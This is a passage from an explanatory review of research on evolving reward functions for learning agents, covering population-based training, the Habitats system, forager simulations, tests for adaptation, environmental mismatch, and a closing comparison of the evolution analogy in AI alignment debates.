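Even the difference between 14 and 23 may not come entirely from evolution. The standard points are zero for seven of the 13 events, including being tagged and losing a flag, whereas the evolving agents started with a weight for every event. Keeping those starting weights fixed would have shown how much evolution added. The experiment also had no condition in which all 30 agents shared one evolved reward function, so it does not show that having different rewards helped. The copying rule reduces variety, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of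 keeping the population diverse as a limitation.

Simulated soccer offers a reason to keep that variety. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, evolved reward weights for 32 players in a similar way, again selecting for wins. A reward for running toward the ball soon lost importance, and over time players spread out and made more long passes. The researchers used ten teams from earlier training to test them, and three of those teams formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. A standard rating ranked B first and A fifth, so a search that kept only the top-rated team would have discarded A, even though A usually avoids losing to B.

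### Partners who want different things

Agents with different rewards can also make better training partners. *Social Value Orientation*, a measure from psychology, describes how much someone cares about others with an angle, θ:

reward = cos θ × (own reward) + sin θ × (average reward of the others).

An agent with an angle of 0 degrees is selfish, one at 45 degrees weights both parts equally, and one at a negative angle benefits when others do badly. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that, in several games, agents from groups with mixed angles learned policies that worked in a wider range of situations than agents from uniform groups did. In uniform groups, some agents neglected their own task and did the cooperative work regardless of who else was in the group.

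In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained a selfish agent with partners that had different social value orientation angles, then tested it with new partners. In games where the best choice depends on what the partner does, the agent learned to adjust to its partner, and training with varied partners could help it do well with new ones. In a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, it learned one fixed behavior and did poorly with new partners. The experimenters chose the angles in advance, so the results are evidence that different rewards can be useful, but not that selection would preserve them.

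### How Habitats works

The soccer and Capture the Flag agents had different rewards but the same ultimate goal, to win. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) removed that common goal. Its system, built at Google DeepMind, is designed to produce a varied collection of reward functions and of the behaviors agents learn from them. The system was run in four simulated worlds. In the Card Sandbox, an agent draws cards and places up to three on a table. In the other three, it controls a cart with a pole attached (Cart-Pole), a one-legged robot (Hopper) or a running robot (Cheetah).

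Each member of the population pairs a reward program with a policy that an agent learned from it. In each generation, new reward programs get untrained policies, which learn only from their own reward. Policies that survived from earlier generations no longer change. The system then scores every policy with every reward program, averaging over ten episodes. A pair survives if its policy has the highest score on its own reward and also beats random action.

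For example, suppose three card policies get these scores:

| Policy trained on | Ascending order | Three of a kind | Consecutive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Three of a kind | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Consecutive run | 90 | 0 | 70 |
| Random action | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the three pairs survive. The pair for ascending order does not, because the policy trained on consecutive runs is better at putting cards in order.

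The system also calculates the population's *quality* and *diversity*. For quality, it rescales each column so that the lowest of the three trained policies gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then averages the policies' scores on their own rewards. Here that is (0.89 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.96. Diversity is the average difference between rows, measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so two policies with the same pattern of scores have a difference of 0. This population's diversity is 0.73.

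Two language models then produce new rewards. The Planner receives the scores and both measures. It sets how many rewards to add, selects up to three surviving parents for each, and writes an instruction. The Mutator turns the instruction into a program. One instruction was for a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and a Cheetah policy learned to run backward. Other rewards led the same body to crawl on its belly or jump on the spot.

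### Quality and diversity

Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions that use the same survival rule. In *direct mutation*, there is no Planner, and the Mutator generates a variation on each survivor. In *independent generation*, the Mutator generates new rewards without being given any parents. The table gives averages over three runs for the final populations.

| World | Quality: Habitats | Quality: direct | Quality: independent | Diversity: Habitats | Diversity: direct | Diversity: independent |
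|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Sandbox | 0.954 | 0.991 | 0.929 | 0.668 | 0.391 | 0.382 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.662 | 0.409 | 0.299 | 0.446 | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| Hopper | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| Cheetah | 0.944 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.219 | 0.152 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.747 | 0.383 | 0.218 | 0.155 |

Habitats' lead in average quality depends on Cart-Pole, where its results varied widely between runs. Without Cart-Pole, direct mutation averaged 0.960 and Habitats 0.917. Direct mutation also had higher quality averaged over all generations (0.841 compared with 0.779).

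Habitats leads more consistently in diversity, coming first in all four worlds. However, its Planner is instructed to try radical changes when quality is high and diversity is low, so Habitats is designed to increase the measure on which it does best. Each method's diversity score also depends on its own set of rewards, so the scores are not on quite the same scale.

The choice of language model also matters. In a separate test in the Card Sandbox, Habitats reached a diversity of 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model tried, but only about 0.49 with the model from the main experiment. Habitats reached 0.67 with that same model in the main runs, so averages over three runs can evidently vary a good deal.

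### Survival without an outside measure of fitness

In Habitats, each reward measures the success of its own policy, whereas the optimal reward problem keeps fitness separate from reward. A reward for doing nothing could therefore survive in Habitats if its policy stayed inactive more reliably than a random agent and no other policy was better at it.

The quality measure has a similar weakness, because it compares policies only with one another. In Hopper, direct mutation had a perfect final quality of 1.000. But the same study also counted the distinct policies that beat random action by more than half a standard deviation, and direct mutation's average count rounds to zero.

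The survival rule still removes some rewards. A reward is unlikely to survive if an agent cannot learn it within its training budget, or if other policies can outdo the policy trained on it. In one Card Sandbox run, a policy trained on a reward for arithmetic patterns displaced the policies for four simpler rewards, including one for ascending order. This narrowed the population's range of behaviors until the Planner and Mutator added new rewards, such as one for three different even cards.

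Such takeovers resemble the results that Singh and colleagues found for lone agents. In the example with three card policies, if fitness is the score for ascending order, the fitness-based reward leads to a score of 80 and the reward for consecutive runs leads to 90. This is a reason to learn from the second reward, but not to stop caring about ascending order. But Habitats discards the reward for ascending order, and with it the measure by which the second reward was better. It therefore tends to remove goals that agents can reach better by pursuing something else.

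### The reuse test

As an outside measure, Bolouri and colleagues tested whether the evolved policies helped with ten card tasks they had chosen before evolution began. They took 15 policies at random from each final population and stopped them from learning. A new agent then learned which of the 15 to follow at each step. Its opponent was a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new agent won, counting a tie as half a win.

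| Episodes of new training | Habitats | Direct mutation | Independent generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.067 |
| 5,000 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.617 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 20,000 | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.467 |

After a quarter of the training, the new agent with Habitats policies nearly matched the policy trained from scratch, and after half it did better. This is evidence that the evolved policies are useful for something besides their own rewards. But direct mutation did about as well at 5,000 episodes, so the Planner made only a small difference, and only later.

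At 10,000 episodes, the agent with Habitats policies tied on five tasks, won on three and lost on one. On the remaining task, emptying the hand quickly, it appears from the published averages to have won two runs very narrowly and lost the third. Those two narrow wins account for most of its lead over direct mutation, even though direct mutation had the higher average score on that task.

The tasks were also not entirely new to the evolved policies. They included sorting cards in ascending order, collecting three of a kind and placing two matching cards around a different one, and Habitats had invented rewards for all three. The prompts did not mention the tasks, but a language model asked to invent simple card games may well arrive at the same ones as a researcher. Bolouri and colleagues ran the reuse test only in the Card Sandbox, so there is no similar evidence for the three simulated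 bodies.

The comparison also leaves out the training needed to evolve the policies. Each of the 15 had trained for 20,000 episodes, or 300,000 in total, not counting the policies that died out. If reusing them saves 10,000 episodes per task, they would have to help with at least 30 tasks to save as many episodes as their own training took.

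## Telling an adapted reward from chance and side effects

In Habitats, the designers wrote the survival rule, so anyone can look up why a particular reward survived. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) left survival to births and deaths, which makes the reasons harder to find. In two of its five runs on the standard field, foragers ended up with a strong reward for exertion. This reward may have spread because it got young foragers moving, or because the lineage that carried it was lucky or benefited from its reward for food. The reward for exertion is an adaptation only if its own effects helped earlier carriers reproduce.

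### The Price equation

George Price found an equation for how selection changes the average of an inherited trait. Borgstede, in *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, gives its simplest form:

Δz̄ = cov(z, w/w̄).

Here z is one individual's value of the trait, such as its food weight, and w is its number of offspring. A bar marks an average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring. The covariance, cov, is the average product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. So the average food weight rises if foragers with higher weights tend to have more offspring, and falls if they tend to have fewer.

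Take four foragers with two reward weights each:

| Forager | Food weight | Second weight | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Their average food weight is 1.5, and they have one child each on average. Multiplying each food weight by the number of children gives 0, 1, 2 and 6, which average 2.25. The covariance is 2.25 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.75, so the average food weight rises from 1.5 to 2.25. The children's food weights are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which also average 2.25. Their second weights are 1, −1, 0 and 0, which average zero, as their parents' did.

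This form of the equation assumes that children inherit their parent's weights exactly. With mutation, it must also include the average change from parent to child. On Kanagawa and Doya's field, that change is a slight pull toward zero, because a high weight has less room to rise to the limit of 10 than to fall. For a weight of 5, the pull is about 0.007 per birth.

The equation holds no matter why some foragers have more children than others. If a lottery had decided which foragers had 0, 1, 1 and 2 children, the average food weight would still have risen by 0.75 one time in twelve.

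A weight can also rise because it occurs together with a useful one. Suppose the second weights were −1, 0, 0 and 1 instead, and had no effect on anything. Their average would still rise from 0 to 0.5, because forager D has both the highest food weight and the highest second weight. Each forager's number of children would be exactly its second weight plus one, so a statistician who had only these numbers would attribute all the differences in number of children to the useless weight. The only way to find out which weight matters is to change one and keep the other the same.

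### Other reasons a weight can spread

This kind of *hitchhiking* is hard to avoid on Kanagawa and Doya's field because each forager inherits both weights from a single parent, so only a new mutation can change one weight without the other. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) report in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that agents in Ackley and Littman's world could also mate. Mating mixes the genes of two parents, which gradually separates useful genes from useless ones.

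Chance changes in a population's traits are called *drift*, and they matter more in small populations. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) gives the rule of thumb that the worse variant of a trait will often take over by chance when N × s is about 1 or less, where N is the population size and s is the better variant's proportional advantage. Helpful mutations also usually disappear soon after they arise. One with a 5% advantage has about a 10% chance of becoming established.

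Kanagawa and Doya tuned their field to hold 130 to 150 foragers, so chance can easily outweigh any advantage below about 0.7%. Their 2025 study had an average of 349 prey but only 23 predators, which puts the threshold at about 0.3% for prey and 4% for predators. The predators' weight for motor action became positive in some runs and negative in others. Kanagawa and Doya point to the predators' need to save energy, but drift among 23 animals could produce the same split.

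Drift can produce large weights too. Mutations in the 2024 study occasionally change a weight by a large amount, and these changes add up. If selection had no effect and the weights had no limits, a weight that started at zero would be more than 7 from zero after 350 generations about half the time. So a weight as large as 5 is not in itself evidence of selection.

Some weights drift because they make little difference to their carriers. In the experiment with poor food, the field held up to 90 normal items and 30 poor ones. A forager that ate them in that proportion would get about 6% of its energy from poor food, so it hardly matters whether the forager likes it. This may be why the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive. The reward for poison is harder to explain this way. With up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, a forager that ate both indiscriminately would lose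 13% to 20% of the energy it got from normal food, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the poison is right. Selection should act on a loss that large, unless the foragers ate little poison despite their reward for it.

Learning can also hide a bad inherited reward. Suppose a forager gets a reward of 5 for eating but a penalty of 0.01 for each step it spends near food. An approach of ten steps brings a total penalty of 0.1, so the forager still learns to approach and eat, and selection against the penalty is weak.

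In Ackley and Littman's world, good inherited actions can hide a bad evaluation network from selection, and the genetic variation between agents suggests when this began. Mitchell and Forrest describe how the genes for judging closeness to food at first varied less across the population than the genes for the agents' initial actions. Later the pattern reversed. Because selection removes harmful variants of genes that matter, the reversal suggests that the inherited evaluation mattered early on and the inherited actions mattered later. Shared ancestry alone would not explain the difference, because the same agents carried both sets of genes. But Mitchell and Forrest note that nobody had fully analyzed the effect or determined its strength.

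The reversal may not always happen. Federici argues in *Culture and the Baldwin Effect* that learning can lead selection to favor individuals that learn better over those that behave better from birth. In that case, good behavior is less likely to become inborn, and an inherited reward may stay important.

### Different rewards, same best policy

Even a weight that affects learning may not affect what a perfect learner ends up doing. As with the worm-hunting bird, only the relative size of the rewards matters, so a forager with weights of 5 and −0.5 has the same best policy as one with weights of 1 and −0.1. Adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the best policy either. Every reward function has infinitely many equivalents, and selection cannot favor one over another if all their carriers quickly learn the best policy.

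Actual learners have less time, so the equivalence can fail. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions using the same rule as the bird that adjusted its own reward, with τ set to 1. If the actions' values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. If all its rewards double, the difference becomes 2 and it picks the better one 88% of the time. Doubling the rewards makes the agent explore less, which could help or hurt depending on how much it already knows.

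Very small rewards can fail for another reason. Dividing every reward in Hungry-Thirsty by 1,000 would turn a hunger penalty of −0.05 into −0.00005. This penalty would lower an entry in the agent's table by only about 0.000005 with each update, so small random differences between starting values would largely determine what the agent tried first. The agent could recover given unlimited time, but might not within a short life.

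Shaping rewards work like a change in starting values, so they too matter most to a learner with little time to learn. In the mountain-car task, for example, evolved shaping rewards and learning settings greatly improved early performance. The same reward can therefore be under strong selection when learning time is short and neutral when it is long.

This may have happened on Kanagawa and Doya's fields. A forager on the small field lived long enough for about 118 policy updates on average, compared with about six on the standard field. It had far more time to overcome a poor reward function, which may be one reason the weights hardly evolved there.

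A simpler approach would be to check whether an evolved reward matches fitness. Borgstede derives such a match for individuals that behave as if they were maximizing their reward. In this model, the reward value of spending a little more time on an activity equals the expected effect of that time on fitness. If every unit of energy were equally useful, normal food should then have five times the weight of poor food, and poison should have a negative weight. Kanagawa and Doya's foragers did not evolve these weights, but their rewards could still be adaptations, because a limited learner may do better with a reward that differs from fitness.

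### Plausible stories and the standard of proof

Biologists have long argued over how much evidence is needed to call a trait an adaptation. Gould and Lewontin took their title from the spandrels of St. Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support the dome. Any dome on rounded arches leaves such spaces, and artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the building was designed around them. Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making a similar mistake when they divide an animal into separate traits, invent a use for each one and treat that use as the reason the trait exists.

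One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is David Barash's study of bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward. The returning males attacked the model and their own mates the first time, but much less the next two times. Barash's explanation was that a male has more to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin point out that the males may just have learned that the model was harmless. Barash had not shown the model to any male for the first time after the eggs were laid, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

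When other researchers repeated the study with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement mates were scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would be unlikely to find another. Gould and Lewontin objected that this kind of reasoning can be made to fit any result.

Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, replied to Gould and Lewontin with a parody of their style and a serious defense of adaptationism. He concedes that biologists in the 1970s sometimes proposed adaptations faster than they tested them, but argues that such hypotheses are testable and that testing takes time. Many papers that cite Gould and Lewontin consider other explanations, find that they don't work in the case at hand, and settle on adaptation.

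Both sides require more than a plausible story to show that a trait is an adaptation. Gould and Lewontin accept that natural selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, and Queller accepts that a claim of adaptation needs testing. The practical question is which tests a claim about rewards has to pass. Such claims are easier to test in simulations than in bluebirds, because an experimenter can rerun a simulated population's history and change one weight at a time.

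### Four tests

The first test is to compare the evolved weights with those that mutation alone would produce. Kanagawa and Doya did this with a random walk, in which weights mutated repeatedly without selection. The random-walk weights stayed near zero at first and later spread toward the four corners of the permitted range. Most of the evolved weights made food rewarding, so Kanagawa and Doya concluded that evolution had taken place.

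However, a random walk does not model family relationships, so it cannot reproduce hitchhiking or the resemblance between relatives. A better comparison would add a third weight that foragers inherit with the usual mutations but that has no effect on their reward. If the action weight varied between runs in the same way as this dummy weight, it would show no sign of selection.

The second test is to repeat the whole run. The last 5,000 foragers in one run are close relatives, so their similar weights count as roughly one observation. Across the standard and moving-food fields, the food weight became positive in all ten runs. If drift were equally likely to push it either way, all ten would be positive only about one time in 1,000. The ten runs are therefore good evidence of selection for a positive food weight. Repetition does not rule out hitchhiking, but a useless weight should not hitchhike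 in the same direction every time unless something ties it to a useful one.

The third test is a competition between foragers that have the evolved reward and foragers that differ from them in one weight. An experimenter would fill half of the field with each group, turn off mutation, and count the descendants. This removes hitchhiking, because the groups differ in nothing else. The test also fits a standard described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of adaptationism, by which a trait is locally optimal if it is better than every alternative the organism could have without being redefined.

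One competition would not be enough to distinguish a small advantage from chance. With a 5% advantage per generation, a reward carried by half of the population would spread to about 62% in ten generations. But in a population of 140, chance alone typically moves the share by about 13 percentage points in that time. Twenty repetitions would reduce the uncertainty in the average to about 3 points. Kanagawa and Doya's full runs took 10 to 12 hours for 300 to 400 generations, so twenty repetitions should take less than a day. Some competitions should also start with the evolved reward rare and others with it common, because its success may depend on how many others carry it.

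Winning these competitions would show that a reward is adaptive now. To show that it is an adaptation, the experimenter would need to go back to the birth at which the weight changed and rerun the simulation many times, with and without that change. Kanagawa and Doya's 2025 study includes the kind of family trees this requires. In one run, a lineage with more fear overtook a more sociable one. This looks like a natural competition, but it happened only once, and the lineages differed in more than one weight.

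The fourth test is to transplant a reward into another learner, body or world. If a reward makes up for a limit, it should lose its advantage when that limit is gone and keep the advantage in other worlds where the limit still matters. A transplant can help identify what a reward does, but it does not show how the reward spread.

Researchers have run parts of these tests:

| Test | Studies | What they compared |
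|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Kanagawa and Doya | Evolved weights with a random walk |
| Repeated runs | Kanagawa and Doya, in both studies | Usually five runs per condition |
| Repeated runs | Bolouri and colleagues | Three runs per method |
| Altered rewards | Singh and colleagues | Thousands of reward functions, each tested on a lone agent |
| Competition | Abrantes and colleagues | Families trained by two methods, not single reward weights |
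| Transplant | Zheng and colleagues | The same reward with new controls and another learning algorithm |
| Transplant | Sorg and colleagues | The same weights in a second world |
| Transplant | Elfwing and colleagues | Rewards from simulation in a real robot |

The transplants all used rewards from central scoring or gradient methods. The origin of Kanagawa and Doya's rewards is the most in doubt, and the two have not tested those rewards in a controlled competition or a transplant.

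### The reward for exertion

On the standard field, the action weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. Five runs can't split more evenly, so the sign of the weight is no evidence of selection. The small size of the negative weights may be some evidence, however. If "slightly negative" means between −1 and 0, a drifting weight would end up in that range only about 5% of the time, but the weights in three of the five runs did. Selection may have removed strongly negative weights, which would discourage a forager from moving at all, while positive ones drifted.

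The action weight was mostly negative in all five runs on the moving-food field, which seems to support selection more clearly than the results on the standard field. But the fields differ by only two positive runs, both on the standard field. If those two had fallen at random among the ten runs, both would have been on the standard field 22% of the time.

The 2025 study provides better evidence. Kanagawa and Doya report that the prey's action weight was consistently positive, and they take this to mean that constant movement or exploration was an advantage. With drift alone, five runs would agree in direction about one time in sixteen. The action weight was also largely positive in the world with pitfalls and no predators, so escape from predators is probably not the whole explanation. However, the results exclude two of the seven pitfall runs because the agents died out. If the action weights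 in those populations were different, excluding them would make the results look more consistent than they were.

Together, these results make it likely that selection favored a reward for exertion in at least some of these worlds, but they don't show how the reward benefited its carriers. Kanagawa and Doya guess that it helps the young but can handicap adults. Similarly, *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* (Gems and Kern, 2024) describes how selection can favor gene variants that increase fitness early in life and cause disease later.

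The timing of births complicates this trade-off for the foragers. The average forager lived 6,310 steps, but a generation took about 26,000 to 34,000 steps (ten million steps divided by 300 to 400 generations). The foragers that passed on their rewards were therefore typically much older than the average age at death. A reward for exertion had to help them through their first few policy updates without doing too much harm during the next twenty or so.

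An experimenter could test this directly by setting the action weight to zero once a forager had completed, say, ten updates. If Kanagawa and Doya are right, these foragers should leave more descendants than those that keep the reward for life, and both groups should leave more than foragers that never had it. Giving newborns an already trained policy should remove the benefit. If the weight merely hitchhiked, setting it to zero at birth should make no difference.

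Even if the reward passed this test, the split between runs might have no adaptive explanation. Gould and Lewontin describe West Indian land snails that live on windy, rocky coasts and almost always have white, thick, squat shells. Different populations develop these traits in different ways, and all 12 combinations of those ways occur in the Bahamas. The shells are adaptations, but which combination a population has may depend only on which mutations came first. Similarly, foragers might survive either by moving constantly and running into food or by saving energy and searching for it. An early mutation could then determine which reward a run ended up with.

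## What evolved rewards do when the environment changes

Selection favors a reward function for its effects in the environments where its carriers live. In Kanagawa and Doya's world with pitfalls, agents evolved a reward for being near a pitfall because food had piled up there. If the experimenters had then spread the food evenly, the next generation would have inherited the same reward and learned just as well to stay near the pitfalls, risking more falls without finding more food there. Biologists call it *mismatch* when a trait that selection favored in one environment does harm, or no longer helps, in another. In Sterelny and Griffiths's terms, such a reward may still be an adaptation even though it is no longer adaptive.

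### When learning well makes things worse

When a reward no longer matches what benefits an animal, a good learner can do worse than a bad one. Suppose a forager gets a reward of 1 for each sweet berry and nothing for a bitter one. Sweet berries hold 1 unit of energy and bitter ones 0.5, so foragers that learn to eat only sweet berries do best, and the reward spreads through the population. Then a new plant replaces the sweet one, with berries that taste equally sweet but hold only 0.1 units. A forager that has learned perfectly now gets 1 unit of energy from ten berries, while one that has learned nothing and eats both kinds equally gets 3. The good learner still collects as much reward as its ancestors did, so learning doesn't change its behavior.

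Evolved rewards cause problems when something the agent likes changes its effect on fitness. Many other changes do no such harm. If the sweet berries merely grow somewhere else, the forager can learn the new place, and the old reward will guide it there. Selection may also have already adapted the reward to the change, as in the version of Boxes where food appeared only halfway through every life.

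Mismatch can also arise because the agent has changed. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the reward function that suits a short life penalizes eating fish. An agent that inherited this reward function and lived for 100,000 steps would have enough time to learn to fish, but the penalty would still lead it to avoid fish.

### Rewards tied to bodily needs

Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, studied a change that evolved rewards handle well. Their simulated animals had one or two drives, such as energy, with levels from 0.1 to 1.0. Each action raised a drive by 0.1, lowered it by 0.1 or left it alone. Fitness measured how well an animal filled its drives and kept them full. A genetic algorithm evolved the reward for each change of level, and the animals used Q-learning to learn which actions to take. Other animals inherited a finished table of action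 values and did not learn.

In the hardest test, the effects of the actions reversed every generation, so an action that had filled a drive now drained it. After early fluctuations, the best animals with evolved rewards reached the maximum score generation after generation. Those with inherited action values did badly throughout. Even when the reversal came only once in 600 generations, their fitness dropped suddenly at each reversal.

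The evolved rewards kept working because a full drive is good in both versions of the world, and only the way to fill it changes. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues' learned rewards still worked when the controls were reversed.

Researchers from the same laboratory later compared the signals that an inherited evaluation can use in an unstable environment. Adding the levels of internal drives to what the animal perceived improved performance significantly, and using the drives alone worked better still. The second result is surprising because extra inputs cannot lower the best achievable fitness. Perceptual inputs probably hurt performance by giving evolution more chances to attach reward to a cue, such as sweetness, that later loses its meaning. *Hedonic value enhancing adaptation for motivated agents* (2013) also reports that how an agent's needs alter its reward strongly affects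 how stable it keeps its body.

An internal drive is still only a proxy for reproduction. Damoulas and colleagues defined fitness as having full drives, so drives and fitness could not diverge in their worlds.

### Coins, vitamins and poisons

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) tests a harder change, in which a rewarded activity becomes deadly. The simulated animals, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds, eat plants and mate by touching. Their reward function includes 0.3 per unit of food, 1 for each offspring, −1 for dying early and 0.3 for picking up a coin. Coins do nothing for an Ent and take time and energy to collect, but four of them bring more reward than one offspring.

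Populations whose behavior no longer changed survived when 30 or fewer new coins appeared every ten seconds. With 50 or more, they always died out because the Ents spent too much time on coins. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 coins, rose steadily to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds, and kept rising until the run ended at 20,000 seconds.

In some populations the reward function could change at each birth. An Ent inherits its reward values from its mother, along with the amount of each kind of reward to expect by a given age. When the Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the rewards the Ent has collected with those expected. If it has collected more reward from coins than expected, its child gets a slightly higher reward for coins and a slightly higher expectation, and if it has collected less, both go down. These changes depend on the mother's experience, unlike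 the random mutations in Kanagawa and Doya's work.

| Population | Survived slower rise | Survived faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards, no learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed rewards, learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Changing rewards, learning | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Changing rewards, learning, evolving bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed rewards only delayed the collapse. Under the faster rise, the collapse came after an average of 7,925 seconds, compared with 5,020 without learning. When rewards could change but bodies could not, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, while the rewards for food and offspring hardly changed. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but did not give up food or mates for them.

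Mismatch was only part of the reason for the collapse. Bailey points out that the Ents would have received more reward, even under the fixed reward function, if they had collected fewer coins and lived longer. They died out before they learned to do so. In the berry example, better learning would not help, because the learner is already perfect and eating the useless berries brings it the most reward. For the Ents, lowering the reward for coins may have helped partly by making good behavior easier to learn.

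Allowing bodies to evolve could help a population survive or cause it to collapse. Under the slower rise, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived, and grew so numerous that they could collect nearly all the coins without dying out. Under the faster rise, every population collapsed before its bodies had changed much. Bailey suspects that random variation in body traits did more harm than good under such stress.

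In other runs, Bailey made the coins useful or harmful. When they worked as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, the reward for coins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, and the reward for food fell. The rise took about 4,000 seconds with strong vitamins and 8,000 with weak ones. When the coins were a weak poison whose supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived, and the reward for coins fell to about 0.01. With a strong poison whose supply rose quickly, all 12 died out. Bailey attributes the difference to how quickly the supply rose, but the poison was also stronger in the second test.

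Bailey also introduced items that the Ents had never met, with the reward for picking one up starting at 0.001. Useless coins stayed unrewarded and mostly uncollected for 20,000 seconds, while the reward for vitamins reached its maximum after about 15,000 seconds. However, the reward function already included these items, and the method cannot add a reward for something the experimenter left out.

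These rewards may not be inherited traits in the same sense as a forager's weights. All the Ents share one policy network, and Bailey does not list an Ent's own reward values among its inputs. An Ent with a lower reward for coins therefore does not avoid them more than its neighbors do. Its reward only slightly changes what the whole population learns, a process Bailey compares to a majority vote. Mothers that happened to collect few coins had more children, and the update rule gave those children a lower reward for coins. An adaptation would have to spread by improving its carriers' behavior, but the low reward spread because of the mothers' experience.

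Bailey also did not test a population in which reward values mutated at random, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary evolution could have kept up. Evolution would have had little time, since 20,000 seconds is only 100 maximum lifespans.

### Agents that choose their own goals

An agent that could change its own reward could adapt it to a new environment without waiting for the next generation. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that agents derive their objectives from their own features, such as how well they can predict reward. The agent chooses a goal using a measure called a *subjective function*, then gets a reward of 1 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise.

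Gershman's main example is *expected prediction error*. Let V̂ be the agent's estimate of how much discounted reward it will get while pursuing a goal. The prediction error at each step is

δ_t = R_g(s_t) + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t).

It is positive when things go better than the agent expected. If V̂ stays fixed, the discounted sum of these errors is

𝔼 Σ_t γ^t δ_t = V(s_0) − V̂(s_0),

where V is the true value. The intermediate terms cancel, just as they do for a shaping reward. In fact, the prediction error is the goal's reward plus a shaping reward with V̂ as its potential. It therefore doesn't change the best way to reach a given goal, but it does change which goal the agent chooses.

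Suppose an agent can pursue three goals. The first has a true value of 0.9, and the agent knows it. The second could bring 0.6, but the agent expects only 0.2. The third is impossible, and the agent expects nothing from it. An agent that maximizes value will choose the first goal every time. An agent that maximizes expected prediction error will choose the second until it has mastered it and then move on, because the second goal offers an improvement of 0.4 and the others offer none.

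Gershman cites experiments in which young children do something similar. When adults told four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil, most took one within easy reach. When the adults suggested making a game of it, the children preferred pencils they had to jump for.

Such an agent might stop collecting coins once it had mastered the skill, but it might lose interest in finding food for the same reason. Gershman suggests mixing value back into the measure, so that an agent can still prefer a goal it knows well. But this value depends on the goal the agent has chosen, and that goal need not help it survive. Gershman notes that an agent that enjoyed falling off cliffs would not live long. The rule for choosing goals would therefore be a trait that selection could keep or discard. Like Habitats, the framework has no built-in external measure of fitness. Gershman has not yet tested it in simulation.

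### The evolution analogy in AI alignment

Some AI alignment researchers cite human evolution as evidence that it is difficult to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Natural selection has long favored genes that raise *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the copies of an individual's genes passed on directly and through relatives. Yet people do not try to maximize it, and many use contraception. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that even training on an exact and simple objective does not necessarily produce a system that pursues it.

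*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives one reason why humans evolved to care about things like food and pain rather than genetic fitness itself. Early humans could not perceive DNA or work out how their actions affected their fitness, so to care about it they would have needed an inborn model of it, which would have taken a great deal of genetic information to specify. Food and pain are much easier to specify because they relate directly to what people sense. The paper adds that machine learning seems to differ from evolution here because training data can contain more information about the objective.

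This debate involves two gaps. The *aim-to-reward gap* lies between what selection favors, or what a designer wants, and what the reward function rewards. The forager rewarded for eating useless sweet berries is an example. The *reward-to-goal gap* lies between the reward function and what the trained agent pursues. A forager that always found food beside a red wall while learning might learn to seek the wall, and keep seeking it after the food had moved. Closing these gaps corresponds roughly to what alignment researchers call outer and inner alignment, respectively. Steven Byrnes, in *The alignment problem*, defines inner alignment as having a value function whose estimate for a plan agrees with the reward the plan eventually brings.

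The argument from evolution compares fitness directly with adult values, so it doesn't separate the gap between fitness and reward from the gap between reward and values. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Quintin Pope (2022) argues that evolution acted on people's reward systems and learning processes, and that their values then came from what they learned. The two sides therefore disagree about which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI training.

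| Human evolution | Yudkowsky's comparison | Pope's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive genetic fitness | Training objective | No close counterpart |
| Inborn rewards and learning processes | No separate counterpart | Reward function and training method |
| Adult values | Trained AI's goals | Trained AI's goals |

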